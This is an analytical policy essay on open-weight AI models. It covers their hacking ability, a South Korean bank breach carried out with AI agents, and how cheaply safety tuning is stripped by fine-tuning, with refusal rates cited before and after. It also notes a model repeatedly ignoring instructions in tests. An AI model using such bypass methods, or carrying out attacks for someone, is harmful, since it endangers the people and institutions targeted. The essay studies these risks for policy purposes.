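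*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives results from two tests. In the first, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack from an ExploitBench flaw in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), a difference that could easily be chance. In the second, on 100 tasks drawn from open-source projects, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program 4% of the time and Mythos Preview 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never did. Anthropic regards this as crossing a threshold. A 4% success rate is weak evidence for that, although the first test supports the same conclusion.

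A less formal trial may be more worrying. An Anthropic researcher had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer.

Fasano and colleagues also found that simple methods got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same methods failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Someone who has the weights can also remove the safety tuning. Vonk reports a cost of about $1,200, and the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party put it at a few thousand dollars in a joint report of November 2026. Either sum is small for a criminal group, which may well spend more on the hardware needed to run a model with 753 billion parameters.

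Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and its decision to withhold Mythos Preview looks wiser if the open alternative is dangerous. Anthropic's account therefore deserves less weight on points nobody else has checked, such as the browser trial and the comparison of safeguards. The claim about attack-building is better supported. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54% on ExploitBench, close to the 57% CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview in July. Z.ai also had a commercial reason to report a high score, but later tests by others found a large advance too.

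In one of those tests, published on 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security research firm Irregular gave the model 13 multi-stage attack scenarios. GLM-5.3 completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). It still did worse than the leading closed models, and in separate tests it repeatedly ignored instructions.

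Open models trail the closed frontier by about five months at most in building attacks of this kind, since Mythos Preview appeared in April and GLM-5.3's weights were public by early September. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a longer lag for GLM-5.3, based on the research group Epoch AI's cyber index. The House committees wrote that the assumption of a safe six-month lead no longer holds in cybersecurity. Epoch's figures still show a lead of roughly six months, but they don't measure whether that lead is safe. A browser maker should plan around the shorter estimate, because it concerns the skill that attackers would use against its browser.

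### The record of misuse

People predicted serious harm from open models before GLM-5.3 arrived. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argued that no single task holds cybercrime back, so the danger was a privately run model that could help with many tasks at once. A criminal could use it to manage a team of hacking agents, programs that use a model to carry out a long task with little supervision. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that security researchers worried in June that GLM-5.2 was making advanced AI hacking abilities much cheaper and easier to obtain. In August the security company Dream reported that somebody had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

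The clearest case so far began in South Korea at the end of September. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) reported on 6 October that breaches at seven or more financial institutions had exposed the data of at least 68,000 people, and called the breaches the first known example of AI agents hacking the financial sector. Shinhan Bank alone reported about 25,000 affected customers, and the stolen data included incomes and borrowing histories. *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (Park, 2026) gives the regulator's higher count from the middle of October.

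The cyberattacks seem to have frightened customers into moving their money. Park (2026) reported in *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks* that demand deposits at the five largest lenders fell by about 20 trillion won, or 3%, between 30 September and 11 October. That money was not stolen, and some of it might have moved even without the attacks.

On 7 October, the American security company CrowdStrike published an account of the attacker's tools, which *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) summarises. The attacker used ARTEX, a Chinese-made program that carries out security tests, or attacks, with little human direction. ARTEX needs a language model to make its decisions, and the attacker mainly connected it to DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. The attacker also used GLM-5.3 and the closed model Grok 4.6 in separate sessions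 of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. CrowdStrike thought the attacker was probably a Chinese speaker who wanted money. Investigators had not identified anyone, and a résumé the attacker had asked for help with contained contradictory details.

These breaches are a reasonable cause for concern, but they support a narrower conclusion than the House committees' report draws in presenting them as "an early warning" about Chinese open-weight models. The attacker's main model was not GLM-5.3, and no one has shown that it was close to the frontier. Developers usually give the name "Flash" to their faster, cheaper version. It is also unclear from Lee's summary whether the attacker ran a private copy or paid to use DeepSeek's own service. The difference matters because DeepSeek could have monitored and blocked an account on its service.

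The targets were not especially strong either. Regulators found security deficiencies at 130 of the 555 financial firms they reviewed, and the chairman of the Financial Services Commission admitted that the response had been inadequate "even in some very basic areas". An attacker without AI might have breached some of these firms. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, said that people can now use AI to hack easily without specialised skills. If so, AI would still matter because it increases the number of possible attackers, even if each attack is ordinary.

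A day before CrowdStrike's report, Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote *The ATOM Report*, argued in *The cyber risk discourse is broken* that the alarm about GLM-5.3 went beyond the evidence. More than a month after the weights came out, nobody had publicly traced a serious attack to the model. According to Blanco (2026) in *GLM-5.3*, Lambert concluded that this weakened the case for banning open models.

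CrowdStrike's findings complicate that argument without refuting it. They show that the attacker had GLM-5.3, but Lee's account does not establish what the model contributed to the breaches. The House report from November relies on the same episode and names a DeepSeek model as the one that powered the attack tool. The tests from Irregular and the Japanese institute show what GLM-5.3 can do, but not what people have done with it. On this evidence, Lambert's statement about GLM-5.3 roughly holds. It is a weaker guide to open models in general, because an attacker did considerable damage with another Chinese model a few days before Lambert wrote.

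The lack of cases attributed to GLM-5.3 is also weaker evidence than it seems. When criminals misuse a closed model, its developer can find the requests in its records. Nobody keeps such records for a private copy of an open model, so investigators depend on traces the attacker leaves. A month is also a short time, because attackers have to build tools around a new model and victims may take months to notice a theft. A better test would be whether total successful break-ins rise after a strong open release. Investigators could count those without knowing which model each attacker used, although it would be hard to separate the effect of the release from other causes.

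The Korean case suggests that the best open model's lag behind the closed frontier is an incomplete guide to danger. GLM-5.3's release may have added almost nothing to these breaches, even though the total risk from available models was clearly high enough to hurt sixteen firms. The attacker needed a cheap, good-enough model and a program such as ARTEX to direct it, and withholding the strongest model would not have removed either.

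The case also shows how preparation time is wasted. Korean rules require financial firms to keep their internal networks separate from outside networks, which limits their use of outside AI services for security. Authorities had been discussing since June whether to relax the rules so that firms could find their weaknesses faster, and were still considering it in October, after the breaches. Closed models that could have helped already existed, and many of the weaknesses were basic enough to fix without them.

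### Why the lag may be different in biology

None of these estimates shows how far open models trail closed ones in helping someone make a biological weapon. AISI says its cyber results do not support conclusions about other abilities.

When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on sensitive biology questions, the model answered more of them than the American models did, and in more detail, though it answered fewer than other Chinese models. The test measured compliance and level of detail but not accuracy, so a detailed answer that would ruin an experiment could score as highly as a correct one. The results therefore don't show whether GLM-5.2's answers would help someone who used them.

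There are reasons to expect a longer lag in biology. A computer can check within seconds whether an attack on software works, so a developer can let a model practise thousands of times. This is partly why Z.ai could double a model's attack-building score in two months. Growing a virus takes days and a laboratory, and much of the necessary skill is hands-on and has not been written down. Chinese models also do worse on some tests of knowledge. GLM-5.3's accuracy was only 34% on a broad test of factual recall, well below other leading models.

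Other results suggest that the lag could be short. Much scientific knowledge is in published text, which every developer can train on. On graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 91% and Mythos Preview at 93%. On harder science problems, the scores were about 75% and 83%. Neither test measured whether the models could help a person carry out dangerous laboratory work.

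Even an equal lag would help defenders less against biological threats than against cyberattacks. A software company can write a fix and send it to millions of computers within days, so six months' notice might be enough to secure a browser. The same notice might be far too little to prepare for a new disease, because vaccines and stocks of protective equipment take much longer to produce.

To measure the lag in biology, a government would have to check whether a model's answers are correct, and then whether they help people complete realistic laboratory tasks. It would also have to test a copy without safety tuning, because a determined attacker would use that version. CAISI left the models' built-in safeguards in place when it assessed GLM-5.2, so its results describe a more cautious model than the one such an attacker could use.

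## The argument that withholding is pointless if the rival releases anyway

If a Chinese company is going to publish a comparable model within months, an American laboratory may reasonably ask what it gains by keeping its own weights private. The case for saying that it gains nothing rests on four premises:

1. The rival's open models are about as capable in the skills that matter.
2. People who would misuse the American model can and will use the rival's model instead.
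3. The rival will keep releasing models whatever anyone else does.
4. One more release does not speed up anything dangerous.

If all four are true, withholding prevents no attacks. It also reduces American influence, because developers around the world build on the Chinese model while the American one stays on a private server.

Few people set out the whole argument. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI also signed, comes fairly close. The signatories admit that a developer loses control of weights once they are public and that modified versions are hard to trace. They still oppose early restrictions, which they think could "drive innovation overseas", and they say defenders need models as good as the attackers'. Many of them sell chips, hosting or products built on open models, so they would profit from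 the policy they recommend. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that more American open models were key to pushing back against China (Revell, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*, 2026).

The argument has a Chinese counterpart. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (2026), a senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing the company's weights changes little for China's security. The engineer said that most people lack the hardware to run such large models on a threatening scale, and that the one country that has it, the United States, already has stronger models.

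Others in both countries reject this reasoning. Anthropic did not sign the letter and kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release. The Chinese scholar Huang Li, whose work Cheung and Wang summarise, wants the government to bar publication of any weights that could help someone make parts of chemical or biological weapons or find flaws in computer systems. Huang's rule would depend on what a model can do, regardless of what foreign companies have already published. In Britain, AISI warned that the growing hacking ability of open models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* (2026).

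### Whether the rival's models are good enough

The argument assumes that the rival releases open models as capable as the one being withheld. Chinese open models are about as capable as some American models and clearly behind others. The assumption was roughly true for Amazon's Ergo when it came out, but it is false for the best closed models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, for which the decision whether to release matters most.

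Whether withholding is pointless also depends on the skill being compared. Within a day of its announcement in July, Kimi K3 took first place from Anthropic's Fable 5 on a leaderboard for programming the visible parts of websites, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). In the joint British and American tests, however, K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against an average of 76% for the leading American models. Publishing one of those American models would therefore have given attackers something far better than K3, a difference the website leaderboard did not show. GLM-5.3 has since closed much, but not all, of that gap.

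### Attackers and the least protected model

Someone planning a crime can choose among the models capable of the job, and will prefer one that is cheap to run and whose safety tuning is easy to remove. The attacker behind the South Korean bank breaches used models from three companies, including a closed model, so switching was evidently not hard.

Suppose three open models can all carry out a certain kind of break-in. Removing the safety tuning costs $1,000 for the first, $5,000 for the second and $50,000 for the third, a new American model. A criminal will use the first model, so the American release does almost no harm, but the developer's work to make the safety tuning harder to remove does almost nothing to stop the criminal either. If only the American model could carry out the break-in, the criminal would have to find $50,000, and some criminals would give up.

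Robust safeguards therefore hinder deliberate attackers most when they protect the most capable open model, which at present is usually Chinese. In the example, if the US government required American developers to double the cost of removing their safeguards, the criminal would still pay $1,000 to remove the first model's. If the first model's developer raised that cost to $10,000, the criminal would switch to the second model and pay $5,000. The US government may therefore gain more by persuading Z.ai or Moonshot to improve their safeguards than by tightening the rules for an American company whose model is weaker.

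Most people never try to remove a model's safeguards. A shop that builds a customer service bot usually takes the model as it comes, and if a teenager asks the bot how to lose weight quickly, it gives the model's default answer. Releasing a safer American model would protect these people if it were good and cheap enough for the shop to choose it, even if the release stopped no criminals.

Most attackers may also be held back more by a lack of skill or computing resources than by the lack of a better model. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that when Anthropic found serious flaws with Mythos, it had skilled security experts and enormous computing resources as well as a new model. A release would most help an attacker who had the skill, hardware and motive, and lacked only the model. Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, is unsure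 whether any such attackers are waiting to attack China. The Korean breaches suggest that less capable attackers matter too. The attacker in that case relied mainly on a fast, cheap model, so the hardware shortage that reassured the Z.ai engineer gives little protection against ordinary crime.

### What rivals learn from each other

A developer that publishes weights gives its competitors something to build on. Chinese laboratories built on Llama, and now they build on each other's models. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) reports that Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese company 01.AI, compares this to a study group in which everyone improves by using everyone else's public work.

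Competitors can also learn from closed models through distillation. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of this in early 2025, and Anthropic accused three Chinese companies in February 2026. After Kimi K3 appeared, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable, using a platform designed to switch between access methods and avoid detection. His statement did not include the evidence.

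Outsiders have found some signs of distillation. Kotasthane and colleagues cite reports that K3 sometimes identifies itself as Claude, and a study which found that the older Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used tools in more similar ways than pairs of Anthropic's own models did. Neither finding proves distillation, because a model could learn to call itself Claude from Claude's answers posted on the internet, and models trained on similar tasks by different developers may end up with similar habits.

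The Decoder suggests that distillation could also explain why K3 was much better at general programming than at hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced questions about attacks, so a company copying Claude's answers would get few examples of hacking. This is plausible, but Moonshot may have put less effort into training for hacking. GLM-5.3's gains from practice show that a company can develop the skill without copying it from Claude. Lawfare also doubted in July that distillation explained all of Moonshot's success.

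If distillation does save Chinese companies time, their open releases depend partly on American closed ones. Suppose Moonshot needs nine months to match a new American model on its own and five months with distillation. By selling access to its closed model, the American company brings a comparable open model forward by four months, without publishing any weights. At the earlier example's rate of three extra incidents a month, those four months add 12 incidents. Better detection of distillation could delay Chinese releases even if withholding weights did not. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026) reports that American AI companies want Washington to regulate distillation. But the signatories of the Microsoft letter defend it as a normal technique and want the law to target only unlawful copying.

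Publishing the weights would help a rival more than selling access does. A company that sells access can limit the number of questions and block those about hacking. A rival with the weights could ask anything, as often as its hardware allowed, and could see the probability the model assigned to each possible next word, which is more useful for training than the answer alone. Releasing a frontier model would therefore probably speed up dangerous work elsewhere. Releasing a model like Ergo would speed it up much less, because Chinese laboratories already have stronger models to learn from.

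### Why Chinese companies publish their models

The forecast that Chinese companies will keep releasing depends on their reasons for releasing now. Z.ai kept its flagship model closed in 2024. Li Zixuan, who directs the company's products, said DeepSeek's success with R1 changed the leadership's mind, because it showed that a company could become famous by publishing a model and then earn money from paid access and partnerships. Li also said Z.ai had to publish its weights to reach American customers, who would not trust a service run by a Chinese company.

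Alibaba can give away a model and sell the computing power to run it, but Moonshot has no comparable cloud business. In March 2024, before Moonshot released its first big open model, its founder, Yang Zhilin, said that a company with a leading model would probably be irrational to publish it, and that openness was something laggards might try. In August 2025, after Kimi K2 came out, he described the decision to publish as a mixture of belief and market strategy. If his earlier view was right, Chinese companies are open partly because they are behind, and would have less reason to stay open if they took the lead.

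Analysts disagree about how much the chip shortage explains Chinese companies' decisions to publish their models. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power. The shortage gives companies a reason to let others run their models. Kotasthane and colleagues think it explains little, because Alibaba has the most computing power in China and also publishes the most models. But Alibaba has several times kept its best model closed while publishing smaller ones. Webster thinks the most likely reason is that Alibaba has more hardware to serve users and other cloud services to sell them. The shortage may therefore better explain why Moonshot publishes its best models than how many models Chinese companies publish overall.

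The Chinese government has its own reasons to favor open weights. Cheung and Wang argue that published weights let Chinese chipmakers adapt their products to the leading models, and let banks, ministries and the military run those models offline, where no provider can cut them off. Openness also brings China prestige and puts pressure on American companies' prices. None of these benefits requires every Chinese company to publish its best model. A ministry could, for example, run a closed model offline if the developer gave it a private copy.

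### What Xi Jinping said, and what Beijing did next

On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with a speech calling on countries to encourage open source. Semafor's *Xi Jinping casts himself as leader of new AI world order* (2026) reported that Xi vowed to challenge American dominance by releasing open-source models.

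Webster thinks such readings leave out half of the speech. Xi offered four views on AI development. He called for openness in the first, but in the second he called for awareness of risk and for keeping AI secure and controllable. Near the end, he asked for better measures against loss of control. Webster concludes that the leadership wants both openness and control, and has not decided what to do when they conflict.

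Even Xi's phrase "open source and openness" is broad. The government used it in a 2017 plan, before modern language models existed. According to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, officials also apply it to research, data sets and chip designs. The government could therefore still claim to support "open source and openness" even if Chinese companies closed all their best models.

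Webster considers several events that might lead Beijing to stop open releases. Dissidents' use of open models is unlikely to do so, because the government already watches online communication closely. A serious cyberattack traced to a Chinese model is a more plausible cause, since it could damage both Chinese systems and China's reputation. A demonstration that a model can help make a biological weapon is also more plausible, although officials might respond by requiring better safeguards instead of banning releases. Several Chinese experts told Webster that the Americans would probably run into new dangers first, which would give Beijing time to block a release. If officials think this way, China's releases will depend partly on what happens with American models.

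The government had begun discussing restrictions before the speech. Reuters reported on 7 July that officials were considering export controls on Chinese models. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) calls this a sign of concern about the models' hacking abilities. On 16 October, the commerce and science ministries published a draft covering 23 AI technologies. Companies must register before exporting any of them while the ministries prepare the final rules.

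The draft treats a model as restricted if it took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train, has more than two trillion parameters, or ranks among the ten most capable models in the world, according to a social media account linked to the state broadcaster and quoted in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026). Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is well over the size limit. Models trained on what the government classes as "core data" could not leave the country at all.

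For now, China treats open releases leniently. ifeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), which reproduces the commerce ministry's explanation, says that companies publishing AI technology as open source would receive licences automatically, almost as soon as they applied. The controls would not cover technology that is already public. The abandoned American export rule also exempted open weights, so both governments have tried to control advanced models while leaving open releases mostly alone.

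But the ministry also proposes to ban the export of technology that uses AI to generate malicious code and restrict technology that uses AI to find security flaws. A general model such as GLM-5.3 can help with both, and it is unclear how officials would classify its successor. The registration system also gives the government a list of planned releases and a chance to refuse one. Officials could tighten control later by ending automatic approval for the strongest models.

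The first decisions favoured openness. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained permission for open-source releases by 22 October, according to the same state-linked account. Beijing did not stop Moonshot from publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, although CrowdStrike had by then connected Chinese AI tools to the Korean bank breaches, which were close to the kind of incident Webster had in mind.

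### Companies can close their models too

The supply of open models can shrink without Beijing intervening. Alibaba kept Qwen 3 Max closed, then did the same with the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 and with Qwen 3.7. Two days after Xi's speech, it promised to publish Qwen 3.8, and it did. In mid-November it launched Qwen4-Max without releasing the weights, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Alibaba has changed course so often that its record is a poor basis for predicting that its next flagship will be open.

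These decisions have divided staff inside the companies. Chinese media described a dispute at Alibaba in January, in which the technical team wanted to publish full weights and managers cared more about revenue from paid access. Technicians at Moonshot told The Strategist's writer in May that their research team favoured openness, while the marketing team wanted the income from a closed model. Moonshot, and then Alibaba with Qwen 3.8, compromised by using tighter licences that ask outside hosting companies for a share of their revenue. These licences don't make a model harder for criminals to get, but they show that the companies want revenue as well as publicity from a release. If hosting companies don't pay, the marketing teams will have a stronger case for closed models.

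American policy may also affect the decision. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in other countries. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the rule mainly requires data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies to identify who is using their chips, and sellers to get additional licences to send chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Kratsios had accused Moonshot of using advanced Nvidia hardware in Thailand.

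If the rule works, Chinese laboratories will have less computing power for training, and their next open models may arrive later. They will also have less capacity to serve customers, which gives them a reason to publish weights. Kotasthane and colleagues describe a slower effect of chip controls in general. Higher training costs drive weaker companies out of business, and Beijing can direct five large companies much more easily than several hundred small ones. So chip controls could delay Chinese open releases, encourage them, or eventually make it easier for Beijing to stop them. The November rule is less than three weeks old, so it is too early to tell which effect is strongest.

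Kotasthane and colleagues expect Beijing to begin gradually restricting open releases in late 2028. By then, they think, a few large companies will dominate the Chinese market, and foreign customers may depend on Chinese cloud services enough to stay even if the free models stop. They also expect China to gain less from each release as companies elsewhere publish strong models. A good American open model could therefore reduce Beijing's interest in open releases, but the argument for releasing one assumes that American actions won't change China's behaviour.

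An American laboratory can reasonably expect another strong Chinese open model within the next six months, but it has much weaker grounds for expecting the best Chinese model of 2028 to be open. A laboratory that publishes a frontier model because it assumes Chinese laboratories will soon do the same cannot take the weights back if they stop releasing theirs.

### A release game

A simple game shows when the United States and China would both release their models and when they might both hold back. Suppose the models are equally capable and each country decides whether to release its own. The numbers below are invented.

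A country that publishes alone gains 6 points of influence, and if both publish, each gains 3. The first release does 4 points of harm to each country through misuse, because criminals anywhere can download the model. A second release adds only 1 point of harm to each, because attackers already have an equally good model. Each cell gives the American result and then the Chinese one.

| | China withholds | China releases |
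|---|---|---|
| US withholds | 0, 0 | −4, 2 |
| US releases | 2, −4 | −2, −2 |

If China withholds, the United States gets 2 by releasing and 0 by withholding. If China releases, the United States gets −2 by releasing and −4 by withholding. It does better by releasing in both cases, and so does China. In this prisoner's dilemma, both release and get −2, although each would get 0 if both withheld. A promise to withhold would not be enough, because each country would do better by breaking it.

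In another case, the first release takes 8 points from each country instead of 4, and the other numbers stay the same. The model might, for example, give criminals real help with a biological weapon.

| | China withholds | China releases |
|---|---|---|
| US withholds | 0, 0 | −8, −2 |
| US releases | −2, −8 | −6, −6 |

Releasing alone is now a mistake, because the 8 points of harm outweigh the 6 points of influence. Each country prefers to match what it expects the other to do, which game theorists call an assurance game. With these numbers, the United States should withhold if it thinks China is more than 50% likely to do the same.

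In both versions, a country that is sure its rival will release does better by releasing too, so the argument against unilateral withholding is correct. But in the assurance game, an agreement to withhold would leave each country 6 points better off, and neither would want to break it.

Which version applies depends on whether the harm from the first release exceeds 6 points, the influence a country gains by publishing alone. The misuse that investigators have traced to open models so far looks more like the first version, while a model that could help a novice start an epidemic would probably belong in the second. The harm from the second release also matters. If it were 4 points instead of 1 in the assurance game, a country whose rival had already released would get −9 by releasing and −8 by withholding, so it should withhold whatever the rival does. This could happen if the second model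 were much better than the first at something dangerous.

It also matters who decides, because companies get much of the benefit from a release while most of the harm falls on other people. A company that counts only half of the 8 points of harm is back in the prisoner's dilemma, even if its government is in the assurance game. An agreement between the governments would therefore work only if each could stop its own companies from publishing. Beijing could use its new registration system for this. In August, Washington had no legal tool for controlling published weights, according to Cheung and Wang.

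Compliance would be easier to verify than in most arms agreements, because nobody can publish a model widely in secret. If one country broke the agreement, the other could publish its own model within days, so the first would not keep 6 points of influence for long. Neither country could undo the harm, however, and a company in a third country could publish a comparable model at any time. Countries without leading models might also object, since they would lose free access to the best ones. The United States and China set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents in September, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), so they have somewhere to discuss such an agreement.

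The two governments may also disagree about how much harm a release would do. Webster argues that China already considered itself very vulnerable to foreign hackers, so its officials may think that a more capable open model makes little difference. If Beijing puts the harm from a first release at 4 points and Washington puts it at 8, China will release regardless of what the United States does, and the United States will do best by releasing too. An American promise of restraint would not change China's decision. Washington would first have to convince Beijing that the harm is larger than it thinks, and evidence of what open models could do to Chinese banks and hospitals would probably help most.

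## Whether safety tuning survives fine-tuning by downstream users abroad

The United States and China have no agreement to withhold strong models, so users abroad can keep downloading the weights. Developers cannot see how those users run the models, whether a company in São Paulo downloads Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro or one in Chengdu downloads Meta's Muse Spark Open. The main protection either developer can include with the weights is safety tuning, which has to survive fine-tuning by users the developer does not know.

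Some people fine-tune a model to remove its refusals. Others want better answers about their products or in their own language, and they weaken the refusals without noticing. Still others object to what a model refuses to discuss and retrain it to follow different rules.

### Why refusals are easy to undo

A model gets most of its knowledge from training on an enormous amount of text. Safety tuning comes later and makes refusal the most likely response to a harmful request, but it barely changes the model's knowledge of subjects such as chemistry or computer networks. Anyone who makes refusal unlikely gets answers that draw on this knowledge, without teaching the model anything dangerous.

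*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of removing safeguards from Meta's Llama 3 models, ranging from one billion to 405 billion parameters. It measured knowledge with a multiple-choice test on weapons-related biology, using questions harmless enough that models rarely refuse them, and willingness by how often a model complied with openly dangerous requests. Removing the safeguards hardly changed the knowledge scores, which ran from about 55% for the smallest model to 85% for the largest, but it raised compliance from under 5% in most of the models to as much as 95%. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family showed a similar pattern.

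Dombrowski and colleagues estimate how much dangerous help a model would give by multiplying its score on a multiple-choice knowledge test by the share of dangerous requests it complies with. Suppose a large model knows 85% of the answers and a small one 55%, and each complies with 4% of dangerous requests. The estimates are about 3% and 2%, so the models look almost equally safe. If removing the refusals raises compliance to 90% for both, the estimates become about 77% and 50%. Tests that leave the refusals in place therefore hide most of the difference between the two models. The estimate is rough, because picking the right answer from four is much easier than guiding someone through a real project.

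*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that models refused harmful requests less often in languages with little text available for training, even though their internal activity still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. Strengthening that internal signal restored the refusals. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that ordinary fine-tuning does comparable damage by disturbing the step that turns recognition of harm into a refusal. That would explain why a little training can do so much damage and why developers can often repair it.

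### Deliberate removal

Qi, Zeng and colleagues ran the best-known early experiments, published in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They collected 330 harmful instructions covering 11 kinds of forbidden use, and had GPT-4 grade the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. Fine-tuning on only ten harmful examples raised the share of answers with the worst grade from 0.3% to 50% for a small Llama 2 model, and from 1.8% to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune through its own service.

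Safety tuning has not proved much sturdier in newer models. *Illusory Safety*, published in February 2025 by the research group FAR.AI, reports that after fine-tuning, DeepSeek R1 and several closed American models went from refusing almost everything on a standard test to refusing very little.

In April 2026, researchers from Brown University, Imperial College London, the Anthropic Fellows Program and other institutions published an evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. According to the summary in *Automated draft from LLL*, one tester cut the model's refusals from 100% to 5% in about ten hours, with less than $500 of computing, and the model kept its core abilities. The refusal rate probably started at 100% because the test requests were blatant. Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* reports that, in the same evaluation, Kimi refused significantly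 fewer requests related to weapons of mass destruction than GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5 did.

| Model | Tested | Measure | Before | After | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 2023 | Harmful answers | 0.3% | 50% | None given |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (closed) | 2023 | Harmful answers | 1.8% | 88.8% | Under $0.20 |
| Llama 3 family | 2025 | Compliance with dangerous biology requests | Under 5% for most | Up to 95% | None given |
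| Kimi K2.5 | 2026 | Refusals | 100% | 5% | Under $500 |

The testers used different questions and graders, so the table cannot show which model is weakest. It does show that the cost stayed trivial for a model as capable as Kimi K2.5, and estimates for GLM-5.3 were still in the low thousands of dollars.

Removing refusals can make a model worse at other tasks, though an attacker can mostly avoid this. Dombrowski and colleagues found that fine-tuning lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. A second method, which involved no training, left quality almost unchanged.

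The results for closed models show that withholding the weights does not by itself make safety tuning robust. But a company that sells fine-tuning as a service can inspect the customer's data, refuse the job or withdraw the resulting model. Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about their findings before publishing, so that it could respond. After a similar warning, Moonshot could improve the next Kimi but could not fix the copies people had already downloaded.

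Most people who want a model that doesn't refuse requests can download one that somebody else has modified. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 10a Labs (2026) found 3,471 models on Hugging Face whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards, all published between January 2024 and early March 2026. An average of about 89 were published each month until an automated tool appeared in November 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards.

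Other people then compress these models to run on ordinary computers and post the results under their own accounts, so taking down the original doesn't remove the copies. 10a Labs counted 8,164 compressed copies, or about 2.4 for each original. One account with 11% of those copies has since disappeared from Hugging Face, which leaves more than 7,000, not counting any on other sites.

These figures describe supply and are much weaker evidence of harm. 10a Labs also found 1,643 programs on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended models of this kind. It classed a quarter as explicitly malicious. The rest could serve lawful or harmful purposes, and general chatbots were the largest category. Some people only want a model that will write violent fiction or discuss computer attacks with a security professional.

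People who remove safeguards seem to use whatever models are popular, although American politicians worry most about Chinese weights. Chinese models were the base for 1% of new uncensored releases in early 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and their share has since moved between 43% and 51%. 10a Labs attributes the rise to the wide availability of Qwen, and found no general preference for Chinese models. Their share of uncensored releases is lower than their share of all new derivatives, which Lambert and Brand put at 70% in February 2026. The two counts follow different rules, which may explain part of the gap, but they provide no evidence that people remove safeguards from Chinese models unusually often.

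### Accidental loss

A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own paperwork could weaken the model's refusals without meaning to. Qi and colleagues found that training on a widely used set of harmless instructions raised the share of harmful answers from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2, and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. (GPT-3.5 started higher than in the hostile experiment because the background instructions were different.) Mixing safety examples into the harmless data lowered GPT-3.5's rate to about 20%, still far above its starting rate.

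Later experiments found the same problem in newer models. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 and a Mistral model on ordinary instructions, with every safety-related question removed. The models became less safe, and their safety scores became less consistent. A company that runs one safety test after customising a model may therefore get a good result partly by luck.

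*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial losses in refusals after a Gemma model and a Llama model were trained only on school mathematics problems, though the losses were smaller than after hostile training. The paper also proposes a fine-tuning method that preserved refusals much better while the models still learned the mathematics. A careful hospital could use a method like this to keep the refusals, but the method offers no protection against someone who wants to remove them and can choose a different one.

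The hospital may also start from a model that others have already changed. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) surveyed about 2,700 public derivatives of four small models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek families. To choose models for closer study, it used a language model to check whether the documentation described the task, training method, data and any safety measures. According to the paper, an organisation that reuses such a model often has to decide whether to deploy, block or patch it while knowing only part of how it was made.

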